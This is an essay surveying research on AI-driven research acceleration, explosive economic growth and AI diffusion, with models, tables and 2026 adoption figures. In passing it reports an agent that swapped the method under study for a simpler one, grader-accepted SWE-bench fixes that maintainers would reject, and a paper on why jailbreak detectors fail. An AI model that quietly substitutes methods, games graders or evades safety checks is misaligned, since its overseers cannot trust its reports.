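Small experiments are a poor guide if the best ideas only work well at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's team found better algorithms made pretraining about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the scale of leading models, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Over five years, these rates compound to about 98 times and 7.6 times.

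An AI working with a fixed stock of chips might therefore gain less from new algorithms than the historical record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. If compute is 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases.

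They also give the best reply. AI companies were buying more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suited large computers and little reason to look for ones that suited small computers. Human or AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that made better use of small training runs, as university groups already do. Nobody has searched for such methods with the resources of a large AI company, so it is unknown how much such a search would find.

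A company can also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop from revenue to chips is already operating inside individual AI companies, although investors still provide most of the money. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the table's first row, the ceiling on output is twice the available compute, so at that rate the ceiling would rise from 2 to about 7 after a year and 22 after two. With a low elasticity, research could therefore keep growing, but only about as fast as computing power. That growth faces obstacles, including local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

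### Faster algorithms without broader ability

Even if compute were plentiful, AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms while its other abilities improved slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which produces value in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so progress on algorithms could pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration while progress on broad capability did not.

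Suppose algorithms double in efficiency after twelve months, then after another six, then after another three. If each doubling adds half as much broad capability as the last, broad capability grows at a constant rate. If each adds only a third as much as the last, its growth slows even as algorithmic progress accelerates. A company's research could therefore accelerate without its models getting better at management or medicine any faster than before.

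The narrow side probably includes most tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and much of mathematics. AI has so far improved fastest at these tasks. But the separation may not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with nearly everything.

Algorithmic progress could also accelerate only briefly. In the "growth spurt" model, training a model involves two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Suppose each process uses 50 hours of computing time. Making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5. The first tenfold improvement nearly doubles overall efficiency, while the second adds less than a tenth. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the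 other process too. A spurt can also end because a process has little room left to improve. For example, a program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

Knowing which parts of the training process AI is improving, and whether the number of those parts is growing, would help distinguish a temporary speed-up from an intelligence explosion.

### Practice outside the data centre

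In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automated research would stay narrow because AI cannot become good at most work without practising it. Programming is an exception, since the internet contains an enormous amount of actual code. For most other jobs, it contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took. Reed compares training on such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

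The usual answer is that future systems will learn from much less data, but Reed replies that this doesn't help when the relevant data do not exist. For example, he doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's army. He also thinks simulation doesn't solve this, because an AI that has never done a job cannot tell whether its simulation is accurate. Some facts exist only after people have acted, such as whether customers will buy a product nobody has yet offered them.

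The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A closed laboratory would use tests to improve its models and could not tell when higher scores stopped reflecting real ability. Reed's example is SWE-bench, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that automatic graders accept. He concludes that superintelligence is possible but will require slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy.

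Reed is persuasive about work with slow or private feedback, but he probably overstates how closely practice has to match the task. Skills in language models tend to improve together. GPT-6 Astra also did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which is some evidence against his view that a laboratory could not develop general learning ability without a wide range of real problems. But the games give quick feedback, so doing well at them does not show that a model could learn to run a company in the same way.

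Data may also be easier to produce than Reed expects. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. This seems to support Reed, but they note that companies are only beginning to learn how to build good practice environments for reinforcement learning, and that AI could help design them. Better environments would help most on tasks where a computer can judge the result, so they might speed up narrow progress without removing Reed's bottleneck.

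Even if Reed is right, his argument does not rule out dangers that require only narrow ability. A system that was superhuman at finding flaws in software could do great harm without knowing how to negotiate or manage a factory. His argument is stronger against scenarios in which an AI is already better than people at everything when it leaves the data centre.

### Ten thousand similar colleagues

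Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects a weaker form of self-improvement, in which AI becomes central to research but friction keeps progress closer to linear than explosive. He gives three reasons in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*: the research AI can automate is too narrow, adding agents brings diminishing returns, and people still decide who gets the money and chips.

Lambert accepts that agents will become very good at improving a single score, but leading researchers have to make many ideas work together. He thinks more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other things. He also remembers the excitement around automated machine learning during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022. It was supposed to find better model designs, but it never changed his job.

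His second, more general reason is that ten thousand copies of similar models tend to suggest similar ideas, and a researcher who can usefully direct four agents may not be able to think of work for 400. Suppose 10,000 agents each give a noisy estimate of how promising an idea is, and any two estimates have a correlation of 0.1. Averaging all of them is then about as informative as averaging ten independent estimates. If the correlation were 0.01, it would be about as informative as averaging a hundred.

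The limit on supervision is less certain to hold, because agents could assign work to other agents. The agents would still share blind spots, though companies could reduce these by training more varied models. Similarity also does little harm when agents work on different parts of a project.

Lambert expected AI to make 2026 feel like a huge step, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed does not contradict him. Another doubling in 2027 would be hard to reconcile with his forecast unless staff and compute grew to match.

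### Tests of autonomous research

If research judgement is the bottleneck, agents should fail when they have to choose their own research direction. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, additional credit for chips and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the results.

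Both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and writing so dense that it was hard to see what mattered. The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors.

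The agents' records show how the research went wrong. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors', but dropped them after small, inconclusive tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers were not good enough, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never rethought the research.

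These results come from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. But repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the cause was probably not a fault in one system. Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score.

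The defenders' own trend also predicts failure at projects this long. The human authors had spent months on their questions, and on METR's curve, a model with a 16-hour time horizon would complete only about 5 per cent of 500-hour projects. Two rejections therefore do not show that AI permanently lacks some ability. The way the agents failed is better evidence for the critics, because the agents had time and money left and had received accurate criticism, but did not use them well.

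An earlier test gives some sense of how quickly the weaknesses are changing. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used 2025 models to attempt four machine-learning projects. Six AI agents handled the stages from the initial idea to the outline of a paper, and a coding assistant did the experiments and writing. Three projects failed. In one, the assistant hit time limits after completing 1 per cent of the training steps, and it replaced the method under study with a simpler, more familiar one. It also installed outdated software after being told to find the latest version.

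The fourth project produced a paper on why a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training can fail. Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author, accepted it along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. People helped choose the idea, stopped most of the failing experiments and toned down exaggerated claims in the draft. The acceptance shows that AI could do most of the work on a modest paper, but not that it could do so reliably or without supervision.

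In Trehan and Chopra's projects, the agents often failed to carry out the plan. Those in the later test carried out their experiments and failed mainly at deciding what to do, although the tests are too different for a precise comparison. Agents' judgement could improve as their execution seems to have. The AI reviews suggest one route, because a company could use reinforcement learning to reward papers that a reliable AI reviewer approved. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but caution that both papers were bad, so the test cannot show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

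### How much work can people keep?

In the most recent reply, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines whether research can keep accelerating while people still do part of it. Tadepalli starts with a flaw in simpler models, which assume that enough weak researchers can match one strong researcher. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

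Tadepalli therefore distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Improving efficiency alone leaves the remaining human tasks as a bottleneck, while improving capability alone spreads the same machine labour over more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough, but it does not require AI to take over every task.

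For each kind of progress, he estimates how many doublings follow from one doubling of cumulative research. The condition is met if this value is above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the plausible range for each includes values below 1. When he draws the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions hold in 49 per cent of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the historical data are too poor to estimate that probability. The largest source of uncertainty is how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

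The capability figure is also uncertain. It comes from METR's time horizons and assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. The shadow evaluations suggest that models face obstacles other than task length. If some research needs judgement that longer horizons do not bring, the human share will stop shrinking at some point.

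Suppose people must always do a fifth of the tasks, and AI labour on the rest is unlimited. With Tadepalli's central elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, research output could still reach about 62 times what the same people would produce alone. With an elasticity of 0.2, it could reach only 7.5 times. These figures are calculated from Tadepalli's formula and are not his own results. His model leaves out experimental compute, so a shortage of chips could lower either figure. A critic who relies on human judgement as the bottleneck therefore has to show both that AI will go on lacking it and that more of everything else cannot make up for that lack.

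## Would advanced AI produce explosive economic growth?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, which doubles it every 35 years. Growth is usually called explosive at 20 or 30 per cent a year, and at 30 per cent an economy doubles in less than three years. The part of the catastrophe argument in which AI quickly builds its own factories, robots and power stations depends on growth of this kind. Faster AI research would not be enough, because better software still has to lead to more physical goods.

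### Machines that build machines

Today, extra machines bring diminishing returns because the number of workers grows slowly. A farmer with nobody to drive a second tractor gains little by buying one. If machines could do every job, part of their output could go into building more machines, which could then add to the workforce.

Explosive growth requires machines that can do all the work and also keep improving, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an economy invests 20 per cent of its output, owns capital worth 2.5 years of output and loses 5 per cent of that capital to wear each year, the values that the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti use in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). If machines did all the work, the capital stock would grow by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or an unremarkable 3 per cent a year. If the machines then became twice as productive, it would grow by 11 per cent a year,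 and after another doubling by 27 per cent.

Economists have combined these two conditions in several models. One of the best known is by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in a paper first circulated in 2017. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth, but growth can explode if AI takes over the production of both goods and ideas. They list later work that finds a similar possibility, including a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that many models produce growth of 20 per cent a year or more once machines can do every task, and that some produce infinite output in finite time.

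William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a more empirical case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. If human effort grows by 4 per cent a year, 500 times that rate is 2,000 per cent, or a 21-fold increase each year. At that rate, if AI now did a thousandth as much cognitive work as people, it would catch up in a little over two years and do about twenty times as much a year later. They expect this growth to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, followed by an "industrial explosion" in which physical production also grows explosively.

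In an industrial explosion, robots build factories that make more robots. If the whole system could copy itself every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. It would still need land, minerals and energy, which intelligence can't create, so the infinite output in some models is a mathematical result and not a forecast. But the physical limits may be distant. The sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface carries roughly 5,000 times as much energy as people use. Capturing 1 per cent of it would allow the economy to grow about fiftyfold without becoming more energy-efficient, which would take fifteen years at 30 per cent a year.

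The argument's weaker step is from more cognitive labour to more technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI labour by computing power and efficiency, which indicates how much cognitive work machines can do but not how much useful technology that work produces. They expect mathematics and computational biology to speed up more than drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. The slow fields would hold back the economy less if progress elsewhere could make up for them.

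### The cost of one slow task

Charles Jones has developed the main objection. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects "weak links", tasks that production cannot do without, to delay most of the gains. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings became brittle in the cold, and the quality of its other parts could not make up for that failure.

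Jones's main historical example is computing. People today have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet also did not lift American growth above 2 per cent for long, though growth might have slowed without them.

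Jones and Tonetti express the argument in the constant-elasticity formula used above for research labour and compute, applied here to all the tasks in an economy. Suppose that tasks making up a share *s* of total costs become unlimited and free, while the output of every other task stays the same. The economy then grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows total output as a multiple of its present level.

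| Share of the economy that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Two thirds (all labour) | 1.6 | 3 | 27 |
| 95 per cent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an infinite supply of software would make the United States only about 2 per cent richer, because software makes up about 2 per cent of its economy. An infinite supply of all cognitive work would make it 50 per cent richer. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, even automating 95 per cent of tasks would make the economy only 3.6 times as large, which growth of 2 per cent a year would achieve in 65 years. These are one-off gains, after which growth depends on the remaining tasks.

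### Checking the figures

Published sources make much the same argument but give different numbers. For a third of the economy at an elasticity of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti report a gain of 18 per cent, but their formula gives 19. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports the 19 per cent but applies it to half of all economic inputs, for which the formula gives 35 per cent. The error probably arose because cognitive work is half of *labour*, and labour earns about two thirds of national income, so cognitive work accounts for about a third of the economy.

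*The Compounding Fail*, a Thinking A.I.des blog post drafted with AI help, reports that a version of the essay from earlier in the year put the gain from automating cognitive work at about 50 per cent over a decade. The post objects that Jones converted this to 5 per cent a year, when compound growth gives 4.1 per cent. The objection is correct but minor. Lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 matters far more, because it reduces the gain from 50 per cent to 19 per cent.

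A larger problem is that the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people AI displaces contribute nothing elsewhere. If they and their equipment instead moved to the remaining work and did it as well as those already there, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ), and the gain from unlimited cognitive work would rise from 19 per cent to about 78. (This calculation is not Jones and Tonetti's.) The true figure probably lies between the two, since it takes time to retrain an accountant as an electrician. Spread over twenty years, a 78 per cent gain would add nearly 3 percentage points to annual growth, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but far from explosive.

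The best evidence that σ is below 1 comes from computing. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price collapsed. In slides for a Stanford reunion in May, Jones shows that information technology's share of American output is still only a few per cent. Jones and Tonetti also cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, a related quantity.

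This evidence comes from machines that could do only certain tasks, and a low elasticity does not show that AI will be similarly limited. Software that can drive a lorry, for instance, changes the cost of transport, which is not counted in the 2 per cent for software. Jones and Tonetti themselves calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87 per cent of American business productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most growth came from using machines for more tasks, so AI's effect on growth depends largely on how quickly it can extend that range.

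### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which make more automation possible. In one version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the average for American business since 1950. In the other, all machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they did in the computer industry.

In the slower version, growth stays close to its past rate, reaching 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. In the faster version, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 per cent of tasks can never be automated, growth in either version eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5 per cent a year.

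The two versions differ so much because the feedback from output to ideas and back to output is stronger in the faster one. The paper calls the strength of this feedback Φ, and it is similar to the loop strength in AI research. If Φ is below 1 and population grows by 1 per cent a year, income per person eventually grows by Φ/(1 − Φ) per cent a year. A Φ of 0.8 gives 4 per cent, 0.9 gives 9 per cent, and the slower version's 0.95 gives 19 per cent, though the economy takes centuries to get close to that rate. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, as it is in the faster version, where Φ is 2.06.

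A small error in Φ can therefore change the long-run result completely, and Φ is based on rough measurements. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound for the gap between machines and people in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The near-term results have also changed between drafts. An earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper put output in 2060 at 19 per cent above trend. Projected growth for 2040 in the faster version rose from just under 10 per cent in March to 13 per cent in Jones's slides that May.

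Defenders can accept nearly all of this model and still expect explosive growth soon. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. That depends partly on the timing of automation, because a weak link stops mattering once a machine can do the task.

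The faster version can be checked early because it has income per person growing by more than 6 per cent a year by 2030, about three times the historical rate. If growth is still near 2 per cent by then, machines across the economy will not have followed the path that this version takes from the computer industry. Growth could still explode later if the range of things machines can do suddenly expanded. In a passage quoted in *AI Links, 8/21/2026* (Kling, 2026), Jones calls his perspective "inherently speculative" and expects it to prove wrong in many respects.

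### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, looked for signs of an approaching growth explosion in existing statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, final version published in 2021), he builds a growth model in which the outcome depends on how easily information can replace conventional inputs, and asks what the data should look like if growth were about to take off. A discussion prompted by the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* sets out six of his tests.

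| Measure | Expected before an explosion | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100 per cent | Rising, but a century or more away |
| Price of capital goods | Falls quickly | Falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rises | Falling slightly |
| Information technology's share of capital | Approaches 100 per cent | Rising, but a century or more away |
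| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing |

Nordhaus concluded that explosive growth was not near. Only two of his six measures were trending towards it, and at their existing pace neither would reach the required level before 2100.

There seems to be no full update of the tests, but newer figures allow a partial one. According to Jones and Tonetti, capital's share of American business income was 35 per cent in 1950, 33 per cent in both 1975 and 2000, and 42 per cent in 2023. At the 2000 to 2023 pace, it would take nearly 150 more years to reach 100 per cent. Part of the rise may reflect higher profits rather than automation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* makes a related check of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that growth would accelerate. Between 2001 and 2024, real American growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble,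 and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

These results count against the idea that computers had already started explosive growth. They are weaker evidence about future AI, because the measures might not give much warning. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task. If AI suddenly became able to do most physical work, Nordhaus's measures would probably show it only after firms had begun to build and use the machines.

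### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

Critics often cite a much lower figure from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. He used Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to that part's share of output. He multiplied the share of tasks affected by the average cost saving.

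Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their value. He assumed that using AI would be profitable for a little under a quarter of those within ten years, or about 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments with early tools suggested that AI saved 27 per cent of labour costs, or about 14.4 per cent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

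AI progress has since made most of these inputs outdated. The cost savings came from experiments in which people used early chatbots and similar tools to write documents or answer customers, but AI agents can now finish some many-hour tasks on their own. The share of tasks worth automating came from a study of computer vision, a different technology with different costs, and the 20 per cent figure came from 2023 judgements about what language models could do.

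The result depends heavily on these inputs. If firms found it profitable to use AI for the full 20 per cent of tasks and saved half the labour cost, the same method would give a gain of about 5.3 per cent over ten years, eight times Acemoglu's figure. In 2024, Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and reached a higher estimate of 0.7 percentage points a year. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* reports a later estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, in which AI affects 10 per cent of American output in the short run and 15 per cent over two decades, with labour-cost savings of about 25 per cent.

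All of these numbers are far below explosive growth, partly because the method applies only to small changes in existing tasks. It leaves out new products, robots that could take on other work, and AI that raises the growth rate by speeding up research. Acemoglu's estimate was a reasonable forecast for a decade of tools like those of 2023, but critics misuse it when they treat it as evidence about machines that can do every job. Defenders are equally wrong to dismiss weak links because his inputs are out of date.

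Forecasts of economic growth are still modest when they allow for better AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year. Experts expected considerably larger effects if AI came to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

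### *AI 2040* and what slow growth leaves open

The economic objection resurfaced in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, the continuation of *AI 2027*. In *Superintelligence soon*, James Pethokoukis (2026), who writes about economic policy and is generally enthusiastic about technology and growth, wrote that the scenario's economic argument "isn't great" even if the reader accepts its technological one. He calls one of its key premises plainly absurd and proposes a rule, adapted from the courtroom, that a scenario with one absurd premise should be treated as absurd throughout.

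Jones's work offers a more specific way to criticise such a scenario, which is to ask which tasks a forecast of explosive growth assumes machines can do, and by what date. Kling, also an economist, calls Jones's position "a fairly standard economist's take". If robots can assemble a factory but cannot repair its power supply, the factory will still need an electrician. As a warning about dates, Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

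Pethokoukis's rule goes too far. It makes sense for a witness, because one deliberate lie is evidence about the person's honesty. But each of a scenario's premises can be right or wrong independently of the others. If *AI 2040* is too optimistic about factories, that undermines only the conclusions that depend on them.

An AI trying to expand its own industry might also face fewer weak links than the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti list examples of work that people will probably do for decades: caring for a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. These tasks limit the growth of an economy that serves people. A chain of mines, chip plants and robot factories would still need wiring, but not kindergartens or professional sport. The share of machine-building work that AI can automate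 is therefore a better guide to this scenario than the share of today's GDP it can automate. But machine-building may be just as hard to automate, since it includes a great deal of skilled physical work.

Developments that matter for safety can also have little effect on GDP. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at a time when the United States produced over $200 billion a year, so building the first atomic bombs barely changed the growth figures. An AI could similarly help someone design a pathogen without raising GDP.

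Jones argues that the weak links in his theory may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow the benefits, because damaging one link can be enough to break the whole chain. By his calculation, an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to GDP, but a malicious user could direct it against the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Jones is sceptical about rapid growth but supports much more spending on safety. In his May slides, he values a life at $10 million, similar to the figures American agencies use to assess regulations. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year to remove it. He acknowledges that this assumes the spending would work, but he considers $100 billion a year, about a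 third of 1 per cent of American GDP, easy to justify.

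## How fast does AI spread through the economy, and what do markets expect?

A growth model shows what could happen once machines can do a job, but firms still have to buy the machines, learn to trust them and rearrange the work around them. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this process takes decades even when the technology improves quickly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. A technology that is normal in this sense can still do harm. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and arms races among the usual effects of a powerful new technology.

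Surveys and company revenues show how far AI has spread. Bond markets offer evidence about what investors expect, because people who thought AI would soon make everyone rich, or kill everyone, would have less reason to save.

### From a new model to reorganised work

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides that shares the essay's title, divides the process into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
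|---|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

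A high benchmark score shows progress only in the first stage. A language model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work consists of other tasks. A product also has to work nearly every time. If a system handles 1,000 insurance claims a day and gets 99 per cent of them right, it makes ten mistakes a day. Someone has to check all 1,000 claims unless the insurer can tell which ten are wrong.

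Adaptation is often the slowest stage, and Narayanan's example is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David gave the classic account in 1990. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories. The share took roughly another twenty years to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning long shafts, and the machines had to stand where they could connect to a shaft. Owners who only swapped the engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the work.

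The comparison gives good reason to expect a delay, but it is not a reliable way to estimate how long the delay will last. Factory owners often waited for old engines and buildings to wear out, whereas a firm can rent AI by the minute and use it on computers it already has. Firms still have to redesign jobs and procedures, which is slow for any technology, though AI may help.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill or ruin people. Many systems still rely on decades-old statistical tools, according to a summary of the essay in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*. Hospitals and courts have reason to prefer a simple formula, because staff can inspect it and someone will be liable if it fails. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Thompson reports that radiologists'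 employment and wages are still rising.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also argue that surveys can make AI adoption in medicine look riskier than it is. Most American doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

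### Access is not use

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor try to correct two misreadings of their essay. One is that they expect AI to stop improving. Interest in the essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, which they found strange because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

The other misreading is to confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later, so the early growth came mostly from curious people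 trying it out.

The essay made the same point with a survey from August 2024, in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The resulting gain in labour productivity was estimated at 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that people were about a quarter more productive during those hours. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent of adults after three years, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI could still be spreading more slowly than computers did, after accounting for intensity of use and the high price of a computer.

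A 2026 forum essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that better comparisons are smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread in years rather than decades. It also notes that a survey of adults misses the AI that firms connect directly to their own software. The second objection has grown stronger since 2024, because one programmer can now have several agents working for hours, and a count of human users would include only the programmer.

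The theory is hard to refute because neither a disappointing model nor a brilliant one would count against it, and its authors admit that many readers find it almost tautological. Their forecast that AI's effects will take decades is easier to test. If it is right, firms should be slow to change how they work even though excellent models are available.

### Adoption, profits and revenue in 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, measured by the same Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. If the share keeps growing at the same proportional rate, it will reach half of firms in a little under three years. That would be much faster than factory electrification, but a firm counts as a user long before it has reorganised its work.

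Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, against 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts rising use with flat results. McKinsey asked only whether there was an effect, however, so its figure would not show a small effect becoming a large one. Gains from AI may also not show up in profit, because competition can force firms to pass them on to customers.

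Software is the best place to look for fast effects, since programmers adopted AI early and the models are very good at programming. In research reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The gap between coding and releases could arise if writing code made up 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and programmers did that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent. This is the weak-links argument from growth theory applied to a single industry. It would stop applying if agents learned to do the testing, design and coordination as well.

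AI companies' revenue is the strongest evidence for the defenders. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that it was close to $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion by the end of July. Customers rarely triple their spending on a product they hardly use, so the old survey figures on work hours probably understate present use by a wide margin.

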